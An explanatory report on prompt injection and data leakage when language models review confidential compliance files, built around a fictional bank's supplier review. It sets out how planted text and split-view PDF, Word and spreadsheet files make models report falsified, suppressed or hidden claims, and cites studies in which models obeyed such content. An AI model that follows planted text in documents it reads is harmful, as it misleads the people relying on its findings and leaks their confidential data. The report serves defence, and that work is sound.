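# Prompt Injection and Data Leakage When Language Models Read Confidential Compliance Documents

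## How compliance files reach a language model and what can go wrong

Compliance work is the checking an organisation does to show that it obeys the law, its regulators and its own rules. A bank confirms who its customers are and watches their payments for signs of money laundering. A manufacturer questions its suppliers about security, and a law firm reads contracts for terms its client should refuse. Most of this work is reading, and organisations now give part of it to large language models, which are programs that read text and continue it. Staff use them to summarise, sort or judge documents, or to extract facts from them.

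Many compliance files are confidential, and many come from the party under review. That party can plant instructions in a file, and the model may follow them instead of those from the organisation running the model or the person using it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Confidential data can also leak to people with no right to see it, whether because of planted text or with no attacker involved.

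The best numbers on how common the practice is come from finance. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) surveyed 628 firms, vendors and regulators and found that 52% of financial firms were piloting or running AI to catch money laundering and check customers' identities. That figure includes older statistical methods as well as language models, and most uses of AI in the survey were still pilots. Asked about risks, 74% of firms and 80% of regulators named data privacy, more than named any other risk.

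### A supplier and its five files

Banks have to look into the companies they hire, a process called due diligence. The *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, issued by the three federal regulators of US banks (the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC), lists what a bank typically considers: who ultimately owns the company, whether the company or its owners are under sanctions, its audited accounts, the backgrounds of its key staff, its security programme and any independent audit reports on its controls.

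In a fictional example, Ostrey Bank wants to hire Tavelin Payroll to pay its staff. Tavelin would hold every employee's bank details, so Ostrey wants a careful review. An analyst uploads Tavelin's questionnaire, an audit report that Tavelin released under a confidentiality agreement, scans of the two owners' passports, and a colleague's risk memo. She asks the model for a risk rating with reasons. The system also searches the bank's old cases and finds a suspicious-activity report, a notice of possible crime that a bank sends to the authorities. Ostrey filed it two years ago about another company that one of Tavelin's owners controls.

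| File | Who wrote it | Secrecy | What the author might gain from misleading the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier questionnaire | Tavelin's own staff | Tavelin's business secrets | A low risk rating, and with it the contract |
| Audit report | An outside auditor whom Tavelin pays; Tavelin passes the file on and could alter it | Confidentiality agreement: Ostrey may not share it further | Little for the auditor; for Tavelin, a summary that leaves out failed controls |
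| Owners' passports | A government issued them; the owners made the scans | Personal data of two named people | An owner with something to hide could avoid a match on a sanctions list |
| Internal risk memo | A manager at Ostrey | Internal: it sets out the bank's doubts and its negotiating position | Usually nothing, though a manager who wants the deal could gain a milder rating |
| Earlier suspicious-activity report | Ostrey's financial-crime team | The strictest of the five: the people it names must not learn that it exists | Nothing for the team, but the report quotes payment messages that a suspect typed |

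The questionnaire, the audit report and the passports are outside documents, meaning files whose content came from, or could have passed through, someone Ostrey does not control. The audit report counts even if its author is honest, because the file reached the bank through the company it describes.

Sorting by file is too coarse, though, because a file that looks entirely internal can contain text from outside. The manager who wrote the memo may have pasted in two paragraphs of Tavelin's sales material, and the suspicious-activity report contains a suspect's own words. Each passage should therefore be sorted by who wrote it.

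Some deception in these files has nothing to do with language models. If Tavelin writes that it has had no security breaches when it has had two, that is an ordinary lie, which compliance departments have always dealt with. A forged passport photograph is a separate problem. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists both deepfake attacks on identity checks and prompt injection among seventeen types of attack on financial AI. Prompt injection is text aimed at the model, and a human reader may never notice it.

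### From upload to answer

Software extracts the text from a file and passes it to the model, which never opens the file itself. The extracted text can differ from the page that a person sees. For a passport scan, character-recognition software must convert the image to text, unless the model can take images directly.

The system then stores the text. It typically cuts each document into passages and computes an embedding for each one, a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning so that the system can find similar passages later. Logs of questions and answers accumulate alongside the documents. In the Cambridge survey, 63% of firms ran internal workflows on models that other companies had built, which often puts copies on another company's servers too.

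When the analyst asks her question, the system searches this store for passages that seem relevant, a step called retrieval. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) describes a retrieval design for a system that helps analysts sort money-laundering alerts. Every item in that system's store, whether a policy, a customer profile, a set of transactions or a past case, has an identifier, a date, a source type and an access label. Software filters the items by customer, time window and access label, so the model never receives anything whose label forbids access. It then ranks the remaining items by how close they are in meaning to the alert.

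This is good practice, but it leaves a gap that matters for Ostrey. An access label records who may read an item, not who wrote it or what the writer wanted. If the analyst has clearance for all five files, the filter correctly passes Tavelin's questionnaire and the secret report on one of Tavelin's owners to the model together.

The system then assembles the context, which is all the text the model gets for one answer: the operator's standing instructions, the analyst's request and the retrieved passages. The model uses this context to write its output. Torres and colleagues require the output to have a fixed form: a recommendation to dismiss, monitor or escalate, a level of confidence, a rationale with a citation for each main claim, and suggested next steps. On synthetic test data, their system scored 0.98 out of 1 for valid citations and 0.88 for how well the evidence supported the rationale.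 Citations help an analyst trace a claim to its passage, but they are not much help if the passage contains a planted statement, because the model can repeat the statement and cite it correctly.

Some systems also let the model act. The model writes a request, such as a search, an email or a database entry, in a set format, and ordinary software carries it out. A model with such tools is called an agent. Ostrey's agent might look up the owners on a sanctions list, email Tavelin about a missing certificate and enter the rating in the supplier register. In finance, 52% of the firms in the Cambridge survey were at least piloting agents. In May 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced joint guidance with its British counterpart and four other agencies on adopting agents carefully.

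In compliance work, a model's text can have real-world impact even if the model has no tools, because people sign contracts based on risk ratings. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, draws the line between bad text and real-world impact at the point where a model gets tools, which is too late for this work. If next year's assessment uses the register, a wrong rating also becomes evidence in that assessment. Zeng and colleagues warn about this kind of feedback in automated financial systems generally.

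### One stream of text

The model receives its context as one long sequence of tokens, which are words and fragments of words. Ostrey's instructions come first, then the analyst's question, then the passages from the five files, all joined end to end. Software inserts role tags to mark where the operator's instructions, the user's turn and any material fetched by a tool begin. Developers train models to give the operator's text the most authority and to treat fetched material as information, never as orders. But the tags are also tokens in the same sequence, and how much weight they carry depends on what the model learned in training.

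Role tags may matter less to a model than one would hope. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how models represent these tags internally. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to guess the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the words never changed, the classifier could learn only the tag's effect on that activity.

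Ye and colleagues then tested the classifier on a short conversation about gardening. Passages of the model's reasoning scored 85% on the classifier's estimate that the text was the model's own reasoning. The same passages scored 83% with all the tags removed and 85% with the entire conversation wrapped in tags that marked it as the user's words. The model apparently relied on how the text sounded. This test used one small model, but the researchers found the same pattern in others. The classifier's measure of role confusion also predicted whether attacks would succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out secret data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the classifier found the least confusion and 70% of the time where it found the most.

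If the models that banks use work the same way, they may partly treat a sentence in Tavelin's questionnaire as an analyst's request if it sounds like one. Compliance files are full of sentences that sound like orders. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (Heimann, Taylor and Jacob, 2026) points out that contracts are dense with legitimate directives, such as "shall notify" and "shall not disclose". Neither the model nor a filter in front of it can therefore treat every imperative as an attack.

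### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Programmers had seen a similar problem before, called SQL injection. Many programs keep their data in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. A poorly written program builds each command by pasting whatever a visitor typed into a fixed template, such as "find the customer whose name is" followed by the name. A visitor can type punctuation that ends the name early and then add another command, which the database runs. Attackers have used this to copy or delete whole databases.

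Prompt injection is named after SQL injection. In September 2022, Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model, would abandon a translation task if the sentence to be translated contained an instruction to write something else. This happened even when the prompt included a warning that the text might contain tricks. The next day, the software developer Simon Willison proposed the name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022). He compared the attack to SQL injection because programs built on GPT-3 also pasted a stranger's text into a fixed instruction. Willison later acknowledged that a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, had used the term in May 2022 with the same comparison in mind.

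Parameterised queries reliably prevent SQL injection. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's text separately, so the database treats that text as a name to look up, whatever it contains. Willison hoped models could work the same way, with one slot for instructions and another for data. A reader, Niel Thiart, pointed out that a version of GPT-3 already had two such slots, and that it still followed instructions planted in the data slot. Four days after naming the attack, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023 he had concluded that separating instructions from data in this way was extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, given how models then worked.

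David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that comparing the two has become dangerous because it suggests that prompt injection can be cured. He explains that a database engine executes instructions and stores or looks up data, so engineers can keep them separate. A language model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far, with no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Training it to prefer the operator's text, marking the data and scanning for attacks are all attempts to add that distinction. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is.

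David C suggests another idea from computer security, the confused deputy, which is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges manipulates into using them for him. This closely matches Ostrey's case, where the model is allowed to read the suspicious-activity report but Tavelin is not. If Tavelin's questionnaire can steer the model, Tavelin can use the model's access. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable" and argues that designers should limit the damage a confused model can do. Where an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, the task may not suit a language model.

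The argument establishes that no guarantee exists, but it doesn't show that attacks usually work, and people sometimes confuse the two. Training makes models favor the operator, so *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) overstates the case when it says that a line in an insurance document telling the model to report the claim as covered is "as much an instruction as the system prompt" (the operator's standing instructions). In tests by Ye and colleagues, plain planted commands mostly failed, and the attacks that often succeeded were those that imitated the model's own reasoning. The argument also doesn't rule out a safeguard outside the model, with ordinary code deciding what the model may see and do, as David C recommends.

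His comparison with SQL injection is harder to dismiss. SQL injection became known in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, when much of the web already relied on databases and few sites had protected themselves. A decade of breaches followed before safer defaults made it rare. He fears a similar wave as companies build language models into everything, this time without the ready fix that SQL injection had.

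### Who plants the text

Goodside demonstrated direct prompt injection, in which the attacker types to the model himself. At Ostrey, the attacker would need access to the chat window. For example, an employee might try to get the model to show him a report he isn't cleared to see.

Indirect prompt injection matters most for compliance. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Not what you've signed up for* for attacks in which the injected text arrives inside a web page, email or document that someone other than the attacker gives to the model. They demonstrated it on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which could read whatever page the user had open. Instructions on the page steered the assistant even when the user couldn't see them. David C gives an example closer to compliance, in which a recruiter asks a model to score CVs and one candidate has hidden an instruction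 to approve him in his CV.

In these cases, the user is the victim. Ostrey's analyst legitimately passes every identity check. She has logged in properly, has clearance for the files and asks a sensible question.

Greshake and colleagues considered how an attacker could get text in front of a model he has no access to, such as through pages that rank high in search results, unsolicited emails, and snippets that users copy and paste without checking. Tavelin doesn't need these methods, because the bank has asked it for a document, promised to read it and probably told it the questions. Heimann and colleagues, who work at a contract-review company, make the same observation about contracts, where the model has to analyse the untrusted text itself. A bank can tell its staff to keep a model away from unfamiliar websites, but the model can't review a supplier without reading the supplier's answers.

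### Two harms

Planted text can harm Ostrey in two ways. It can make the model send confidential data to someone with no right to them (exfiltration). For example, the agent's email to Tavelin about the missing certificate might also mention what the bank told the authorities. Planted text can also change the model's finding, so that Tavelin is rated low risk and the failed controls are left out of the summary, even though no confidential data leaks. Greshake and colleagues' original list of threats covered both kinds of harm, including theft of personal data and deliberately wrong summaries of documents. They expected wrong summaries to be more dangerous where the reader would find the information hard to check, and gave large documents as an example, which would include a 150-page audit report.

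Preventing one of the two harms may not prevent the other. If Ostrey removes the model's email tool, the suspicious-activity report has one less way to leak, but the rating is no better protected. Withholding the report from the model makes a leak less likely but may make the rating less accurate, because the model no longer has the most damaging evidence against one of the owners. Leaks also happen without planted text. If someone sets the access label wrongly, a colleague with no clearance might ask about Tavelin next month and get an answer that draws on the report. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends asking, before a system goes live, what untrusted content can enter the model's context and, separately, what private data the system can retrieve, generate, store or log. For Ostrey, the untrusted content is mainly Tavelin's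 paperwork, and the private data is all five files.

It is hard to say how often either harm occurs. In August 2026 OWASP (2026), a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, updated its top ten for applications built on language models. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first and the disclosure of sensitive information second. But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, prompt injection would not make the top ten if OWASP ranked risks by recorded incidents alone. For disclosure, practitioners' ranking closely matches the incident record. Heimann and colleagues know of few documented cases in automated contract review, so they had to build their own test contracts.

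OWASP says few clean exploits reach a public database because teams fight injection hard. That may be part of the reason, but it is also possible that few suppliers have tried it, and the incident count is consistent with either explanation. There is a third reason to expect a low count for compliance files. A leaked report tends to turn up somewhere, and then someone investigates. But if an injection gets a high-risk supplier rated as low risk, the result looks like any other mistaken assessment, and nobody will record it as an attack unless someone goes back and reads the text the model actually received.

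## Checking that the model reads the same document a person sees

If Ostrey wants to know months later what the model read in Tavelin's audit report, keeping the report isn't enough. An analyst who reopens it sees the page, but the model received the extracted text, and the PDF format doesn't require the two to match. A file in which they differ is a split-view document. A supplier can make one without knowing which model the bank uses.

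### Why a PDF has two versions of its text

A PDF stores a page as drawing commands. A command for text gives a position, a font and a series of character codes, and the font holds a small drawing, called a glyph, for each code. To show the page, a viewer looks up the glyph for each code and paints it, without having to identify the letter it depicts.

Extraction software has to determine which character each code in the file represents, because it outputs text. It first looks for a table in the file that matches the font's codes to ordinary characters. If there is no table, it tries the names that the font gives its glyphs, and if those are missing too, it treats the raw code as a character. The file's author supplies both the table and the names and can make them disagree with the glyphs, so a code that draws an R on the page can be listed in the table as an A.

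Keeping the drawn page separate from the extracted text has good uses. It lets people search and copy text set in unusual fonts, and it lets screen readers read the page aloud. Authors can also attach replacement text to part of a page for the same reasons. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) points out that the PDF standard never requires the two to match. The standard's writers did not have language models in mind, since people were not yet using them to read documents.

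### Four families of mismatch

Liu and Ming searched a machine-readable model of the PDF standard for places where two programs could treat the same file differently. They generated 532 groups of test files and ran them through several PDF programs, which extracted different text in 72 groups. After merging duplicates and discarding unstable cases, they had 25 distinct mismatches, which they call extraction gaps. The right-hand column below applies each family of gaps to Tavelin's invented files.

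| Family | Gaps | Mechanism | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic override | 3 | The file declares characters that differ from the glyphs on the page | The page shows "4 controls failed", and the model receives "0 controls failed" |
| Hidden text | 11 | The file contains text that a reader cannot see, for example because it is white on white, transparent, off the page or in a switched-off layer | The model receives an extra paragraph about a clean audit |
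| Reading order | 3 | Every word is visible, but the file stores the words in a different order | In a two-column questionnaire, "yes" and "no" attach to the wrong questions |
| Font decoding | 8 | The font lacks information needed to recover its letters, so each extractor falls back on its own rules | A certificate number comes out scrambled |

In one reading-order test, a person reading across two columns sees A B C D E F, but some extractors return A C E B D F because the file stores the left column first. In one font-decoding test, the page shows ABC and some extractors return CAB. A check that only compares which characters are present would miss both errors, because only the order changes.

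Liu and Ming also define what a faithful extraction would be. Let V(D) be the set of claims a person can see in document D, and Xₑ(D) the set of claims in the text that extractor e produces from it. A claim is material if adding, removing or contradicting it would change the result of the task. Extraction is sound if Xₑ(D) contains no material claim that is absent from V(D) or contradicts it. It is complete if it omits no material claim in V(D). Writing M for the set of material claims:

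- Soundness: Xₑ(D) ∩ M ⊆ V(D)
- Completeness: V(D) ∩ M ⊆ Xₑ(D)

A hidden paragraph about a clean audit breaks soundness because the model reads a claim that a person doesn't see, while a footnote that the extractor drops breaks completeness because the model misses text that a person does see. Changing "four failed controls" to "no failed controls" breaks both, since it adds a false claim and removes a true one. Which differences are material depends on the question being asked about the document. Intake software usually doesn't know that question yet, so a check at intake has to compare the whole text.

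### How often the mismatches reach an answer

Liu and Ming tested the 25 gaps on 16 processing stacks (programs or chains of programs that turn a PDF into text). Ten of the stacks could also draw the page, so the researchers could compare the text each one extracted with the page it drew. Every gap appeared in at least one stack. Adobe Acrobat had the fewest gaps, at 9, and PDFium, an open-source PDF engine, had the most, at 22.

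They then tested seven commercial model services in March 2026, using one-page documents and ordinary requests for a summary or a short answer. They counted a gap as exposed if the model gave the planted claim or answer in at least one of ten attempts. The number of exposed gaps ranged from 12 for Gemini 3 to 21 for GPT-5.4. The one-in-ten threshold is low, but 161 of the 169 combinations of gap, task and service that met it succeeded in at least eight of the ten attempts.

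As a control, Liu and Ming removed the trick from each document and left the visible page and the request unchanged. No model produced the false claim in 1,260 control runs, so the claim came from the planted text rather than from mistakes about the page.

Vendors have since replaced most of these models, but a better model doesn't necessarily help. Three Anthropic models of very different ability exposed the same 15 gaps. GPT-5.4 exposed 21 when the researchers used it through OpenAI and 17 when they used it through Microsoft's Azure cloud. The software that processes a document before it reaches the model therefore seems to matter more than the model. When Ostrey buys a document-reading service, it should ask what software turns the PDFs into text, as well as which model reads the text.

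A model may notice the mismatch itself. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, an algebra quiz in two versions that looked identical on the page. One version had extra text that only software could extract, including a sixth problem. He ran each assistant once on each version. With the altered file, both solved the sixth problem and noted that it wasn't on the printed page. Neither signed the work or said which model it was, though the hidden text included requests for both.

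Howard acknowledges that four runs are too few to give a failure rate, and he doesn't know how either assistant processed the PDF. The episode is still a useful illustration because the assistants resisted hidden instructions but let other hidden content change their work. An attacker may be able to influence a supplier review with such content alone.

### Why filters for hidden text fall short

A hidden-text filter removes text that a person couldn't see, such as white letters on a white background. A semantic override contains no such text. Every glyph is visible and of normal size, and the false version is in the table that matches codes to characters. The filter can delete every invisible word in the audit report and the model will still receive "0 controls failed". In the reading-order cases, all the words are genuine. Of the 25 gaps, 14 involve no hidden text.

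Filters also miss much hidden text. OpenDataLoader, a PDF extractor that advertises protection against prompt injection, closed three of the eleven hidden-text gaps. The service for the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 largely removed hidden paragraphs but let through a few hidden characters inside a visible line. The page showed the review code LARK-27, and the model answered LARK-27XQ9. The same method could change a bank account number that the model reads.

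Looking for suspicious wording has a different weakness, because hidden text may contain no instructions. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 196,682 real résumés from the recruitment software company hireEZ. About 1% contained hidden text meant to influence automated screening. More than 90% of those insertions had no explicit instruction and instead listed skills or invented experience. This is the best evidence in this report of how people seek a favourable review from a machine, and a supplier has much the same motive. A hidden sentence claiming a certificate that Tavelin doesn't hold would look like any other sentence in the supplier's document.

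### Four ways to check a file at intake

A static scanner reads a file's structure without drawing the page. It looks for constructions that can make the text a model reads differ from the page a person sees, such as replacement text, text that draws nothing on the page, and fonts without a character table. Liu and Ming's scanner averaged under 0.3 seconds per file on academic papers, while drawing every page and running character recognition took over 20 seconds on the same machine.

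The scanner flagged all 25 gaps, but Liu and Ming wrote its rules for those gaps, so that result was almost guaranteed. Its results on ordinary files are more informative. Among 5,000 PDFs from the web, it reported semantic overrides in 0.46% and hidden text in 0.48%, few enough for a person to check each one. Font warnings are less useful. They appeared in 6.81% of 4,722 academic papers, and all 30 that the researchers inspected were harmless, mostly by-products of scientific typesetting software. A font warning should trigger another automatic check before an analyst reviews it.

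That further check can compare the extracted text with text that software recognises from the drawn page. It doesn't depend on how the attacker created the mismatch, so it can catch tricks that no scanner has a rule for. Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, built a tool on this principle, with a shortcut that saves time and avoids false alarms:

1. PhantomLint takes a block of extracted text and looks for wording close in meaning to one of ten stock phrases, such as "give a positive review".
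2. If it finds a match, it draws the smallest area of the page that the block occupies and recognises the text in that picture.
3. It lists the words that are in the extracted text and missing from the picture.
4. It reports a hidden prompt if the missing words overlap with the suspicious wording.

Murray ran the tool on 3,257 papers from a machine-learning conference, which took about 68 seconds per paper on a laptop. It raised false alarms on three papers (about 0.09%) and no other alarms. It also found the hidden prompt in all 113 real documents that he knew to contain one. But he had collected most of those documents by searching Google for phrases typical of hidden prompts, which favours a tool that starts from such phrases.

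The phrase list is a serious weakness for compliance work. If Tavelin hides the sentence "The company had no security incidents in 2025", it won't resemble any of the ten phrases, and PhantomLint may never draw the page. The comparison also tests only soundness. It can find extracted words that the page lacks, but it misses words that the extraction dropped and changes in word order. A bank could skip the phrase step and compare all the text in both directions. That would catch much more, but recognition errors would also cause more false alarms, and Murray did not measure how many. Zhang and colleagues get closer to a full comparison with a detector that gives page images and extracted text to a vision-language model, which can read pictures, and asks what is missing from the images. The recruitment company now uses this detector in production.

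Image-only reading avoids the comparison by discarding the file's own text and giving the model pictures of the pages, so text that isn't drawn on the page can't reach the model. In a small check in *Too Easily Fooled?* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2025), none of six models could detect white text in screenshots of two files, although white text in the PDFs themselves had changed models' answers. Liu and Ming call consistent image processing the strongest defence against these mismatches.

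Image reading protects the bank only if the model does it consistently, and the paper's test of Gemini's web chat shows that this can't be assumed. The chat exposed none of the 25 gaps in documents of 1, 40 and 80 pages, which suggests that it was reading images. At 120 pages it exposed 21, with no sign to the user that anything had changed. A 150-page audit report would therefore lose the protection without anyone at Ostrey noticing. To be sure of the protection, the bank has to render the pages as images itself and send only those images, or text recognised from them. Image reading still passes on any visible planted text, and it can misread a digit.

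### What CrackedPDFs measured

Tests can easily overstate how well a detector works. If the same program plants every attack in a test set, a detector can learn to recognise the program instead of the attack. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) tried to prevent this in *CrackedPDFs*. They generated 29,322 PDFs from 4,983 base documents, including 9,774 with hidden instructions. For a paired test, they matched each injected file with a harmless counterpart made from the same base document. They also kept all versions of a document together, so that no detector was trained on one version and tested on another.

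The precautions were necessary. A simple model based on word frequencies got a perfect score, but an audit showed that it relied partly on marker words that the generator had put around the planted text, so Thienpreecha and Subramanian did not count the score as a real success.

They also tested PromptGuard, Meta's classifier for detecting injection in text. Given only the extracted text, it caught 25.2% of the injected files. Extraction had already removed information about where the words were on the page and whether anyone could see them. Their own detector, which uses both a PDF's structure and its text, caught 971 of the 973 injected files in the test set and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless files.

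Thienpreecha and Subramanian acknowledge the limits of this result. The base documents were synthetic and one page long, and all the attacks came from their own generator. They tested no scans and no attacker who adapts to the detector. The detector performed unevenly on types of attack held back from training. On attacks that spell out a message in acrostics, it ranked the injected file above its harmless partner in only 42.4% of pairs, which is worse than chance. The 971 catches show that the detector recognises types of attack included in its training.

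### What the rates mean for 100,000 files

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if planted files are rare. Suppose Ostrey screens 100,000 files, of which 100 contain planted text. The figure of 95.9% in *CrackedPDFs* is easy to misread as the detection rate. It is the share of all files classified correctly in the paired test, where half the files were injected. If one nevertheless assumes that the detector catches 95.9% of planted files and correctly clears 95.9% of harmless ones, the calculation is:

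- Planted files caught: 100 × 0.959 ≈ 96
- False alarms: 99,900 × 0.041 ≈ 4,096

Only one alarm in 44 would be real. The actual counts from the full test set give a detection rate of 971/973, or 99.8%, and a false-alarm rate of 78/1,946, or 4.0%. With those rates:

- Planted files caught: 100 × 0.998 ≈ 100
- False alarms: 99,900 × 0.0401 ≈ 4,004

Now one alarm in 41 is real, which is hardly an improvement. Almost all the files are harmless, so the false-alarm rate determines the workload. Ostrey's analysts would spend about 340 hours checking alarms, at five minutes each.

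The 4.0% false alarm rate probably overstates the rate for ordinary files, because half of the harmless test files were the matched counterparts, which are harder to tell from injected ones. An accuracy of 95.9% on the 1,946 paired files means about 80 errors. The full test also produced 80 errors, made up of 2 missed files and 78 false alarms, so nearly all the false alarms must have come from the matched counterparts and at most one from the 973 other harmless files.

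Ostrey should still plan for some false alarms. The detector raised none in 973 files, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%, or about 300 false alarms in this example, and real supplier files are messier than synthetic pages. The bank can find its own rate by running the detector on a few thousand old files.

The number of planted files is also a guess. If 1% of supplier files contained hidden text, as with the résumés, the detector would catch about 998 of the 1,000 planted files and raise about 3,970 false alarms, so one alarm in five would be real. All these figures assume suppliers use tricks the detector can already recognize.

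### Word files and spreadsheets

Much of the paperwork in a supplier review arrives as Word and Excel files, where what a person sees can differ from what software extracts in even more ways. In *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, Li (2026) tested ten widely used extractors on Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. Li found 19 places where at least one extractor picks up text a person can't see in the normal view, and 12 where at least one drops text a person can see.

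One of his test files, which could have come from Tavelin, is a compliance report with a hidden claim of SOC 2 Type II certification. That certification refers to an outside auditor's report on how well a company's controls worked over a period. Other files rely on what extractors leave out. Some extractors read only the main body of a Word file, so they miss a limit or exception in a footer. A spreadsheet cell can store 1,000,000 with a number format that displays $1,000, and most extractors return the stored number.

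In October 2026 Li tried five such attacks on four chat assistants and four coding agents, including current products from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The attacks succeeded in 64% of 400 trials, and each product was vulnerable to at least one. Li then gave the same extracted text directly to three recent models, and all three gave the wrong answer every time. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the inflated spreadsheet total against the individual items and reported the total as correct, because extraction had inflated the items by the same factor.

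Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Editing Canvas*, found a related problem with formulas. An Excel cell can store a formula and its last calculated result. Excel recalculates the result when it opens the file, but most extractors can't calculate formulas, so they read the stored result, which an attacker can change. In one example, Excel shows 57,299 and the model receives 92,874. Across 21 constructions of this general kind, four model services repeated the planted fact in 48% to 76% of trials. None of them stated it in 840 control trials where it had not been planted.

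A different extractor can help with Word files, but much less with spreadsheets, because most spreadsheet tools read the same cells. Updating an extractor can also change what it extracts. Version 3.8.3 of the common document converter pandoc skipped a text box placed off the page, but version 3.10 extracted it.

Simply flagging these constructions works only if they are rare in legitimate files, and the two studies disagree about how rare they are. Liu and colleagues found hidden sheets in under 2% of ordinary spreadsheets, but Li found them in 6% of a sample drawn largely from government sources. Li also found footers in 56% of Word files, so a footer is not a sign of an attack.

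Li's proposed defence, Prism, works out from the file what Office would display and gives the model that text. It corrected all five attacks and 28 further variants, and it flagged 5 of 193 ordinary files (2.6%). This takes about half a millisecond for most Word files and spreadsheets, but Prism has to render slides and pages with floating text boxes, which takes about 12 seconds. Prism doesn't yet read chart text or printed headers in spreadsheets, and only its author has tested it.

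### An intake procedure

None of these studies tested a complete procedure, but together they support the following steps for outside documents:

1. **Keep what the model received.** Store the original file, its source and the exact text or images sent to the model.
2. **Scan every PDF's structure.** Send replacement text and hidden text to an analyst. Send font and reading-order warnings to the comparison in step 3.
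3. **Compare the extracted text with the drawn page.** Check for additions, omissions and changes of order. At 20 seconds a file, 100,000 files would take one machine about 23 days, so a bank with several machines can check everything. Analysts should look first at differences in numbers, names, dates and words such as "not".
4. **Give the model the drawn page.** Use images or text recognised from them, and draw the pages in the bank's own software so that a long report gets the same treatment as a short one.
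5. **For Word files, extract what a reader sees.** Include headers, footers, footnotes and text boxes. Leave out hidden text, but report it to the analyst.
6. **For spreadsheets, recalculate the formulas and compare stored with displayed values.** Show the analyst both where they differ. The displayed value isn't always the right one: a company that reports in thousands may display 1,000 and mean a million. List hidden sheets, rows and columns too.
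7. **For scans, discard any text layer and recognise the text again.** Scanners often add an invisible layer to make a file searchable, and a supplier could alter it. There is little evidence on attacks through the image itself, since both *CrackedPDFs* and Li's study leave scans out. An analyst should check passport numbers and names against the picture.
8. **Ask for a current format.** Li did not test the older .doc, .xls and .ppt formats or encrypted files, so the bank should request a replacement or have a person read them.
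9. **Hold a flagged file until someone has looked at it.** Show the analyst the page and the extracted text side by side. Many mismatches are innocent, and a supplier may only need to export the file again. Until then, keep the file out of the searchable store, where its text could end up in answers to colleagues who never saw the warning.

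## How planted text changes a compliance finding, and how to check findings

Intake checks compare what a person sees with what the model reads, so they let through a planted sentence in plain view. They will also miss some hidden ones. Ostrey should assume some planted text will reach the model, and check the model's findings as well as the files.

### Five aims of planted text

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) sorts planted text into five groups by what its writer wants the model to do. The table applies these groups to Tavelin.

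| Aim | What the planted text makes the model do | Example at Ostrey | What the analyst sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | Drop part of its task and do something else | It writes an endorsement of Tavelin in place of a risk rating | An odd answer |
| Suppress | Leave out something it should report | The summary omits four failed controls | A summary that looks complete |
| Falsify | Replace a true fact with a false one | An expired certificate becomes a current one | An ordinary answer with a wrong date |
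| Break the format | Depart from the required fields | It renames the field for failed controls, so the supplier register stores nothing there | An error message or an empty field |
| Disclose | Include confidential information | A letter to Tavelin quotes the internal risk memo | A passage that doesn't belong in the answer |

Overrides and broken formats tend to give themselves away. Suppression and falsification are harder to notice because the answer looks like any other.

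### The Purdue experiment

Watson and colleagues at Purdue University measured how often each aim succeeds on industrial paperwork, using six tasks in which a model turns source documents into a structured record.

| Task | Source document | What the model produces | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product data | Industrial datasheet | Standard product record, for the EU's planned digital product passports | 70.4% |
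| Quality control | Inspector's notes and a list of defect codes | Inspection report | 70.4% |
| Chemical safety | Supplier's safety data sheet | Summary of hazard classes | 64.0% |
| Maintenance | Sensor logs and technicians' notes | Work order | 64.0% |
| Procurement | Vendor's response to a request for a quote | Record of whether the vendor complies | 62.8% |
| Customs | Shipping manifest | Tariff code and flags for restricted substances | 59.0% |

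Five models each wrote one synthetic document per task, and the researchers edited these documents to make them realistic. The same five models then did the tasks. Each received the document as plain text, with instructions and a schema describing the fields the answer must have. The researchers put the planted text either at a random place in the document or at the end of the prompt. They designed each attack to leave a recognisable marker in the answer and used software to search for these markers.

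The attacks succeeded in 1,953 of 3,000 trials, or 65.1%. Attacks placed inside the document succeeded 57.0% of the time, and those appended to the prompt 73.2%. The lower figure fits a supplier better, since Tavelin controls the text of its own questionnaire but can't add to the end of the analyst's request. Watson and colleagues suggest that appended text may work better because it is closer to the point where the model starts writing. If they are right, the last lines of Tavelin's file could have the same advantage in Ostrey's system, which puts the retrieved passages after the analyst's question.

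The choice of model mattered more than the task. Attacks succeeded 89.7% of the time on Qwen2.5-7B, 85.5% on Llama-3.1-8B and 83.8% on Mistral-7B, three small models that anyone can download. The two commercial models did better, but unevenly:

| Aim | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Override | 0% | 30% |
| Break the format | 1% | 46% |
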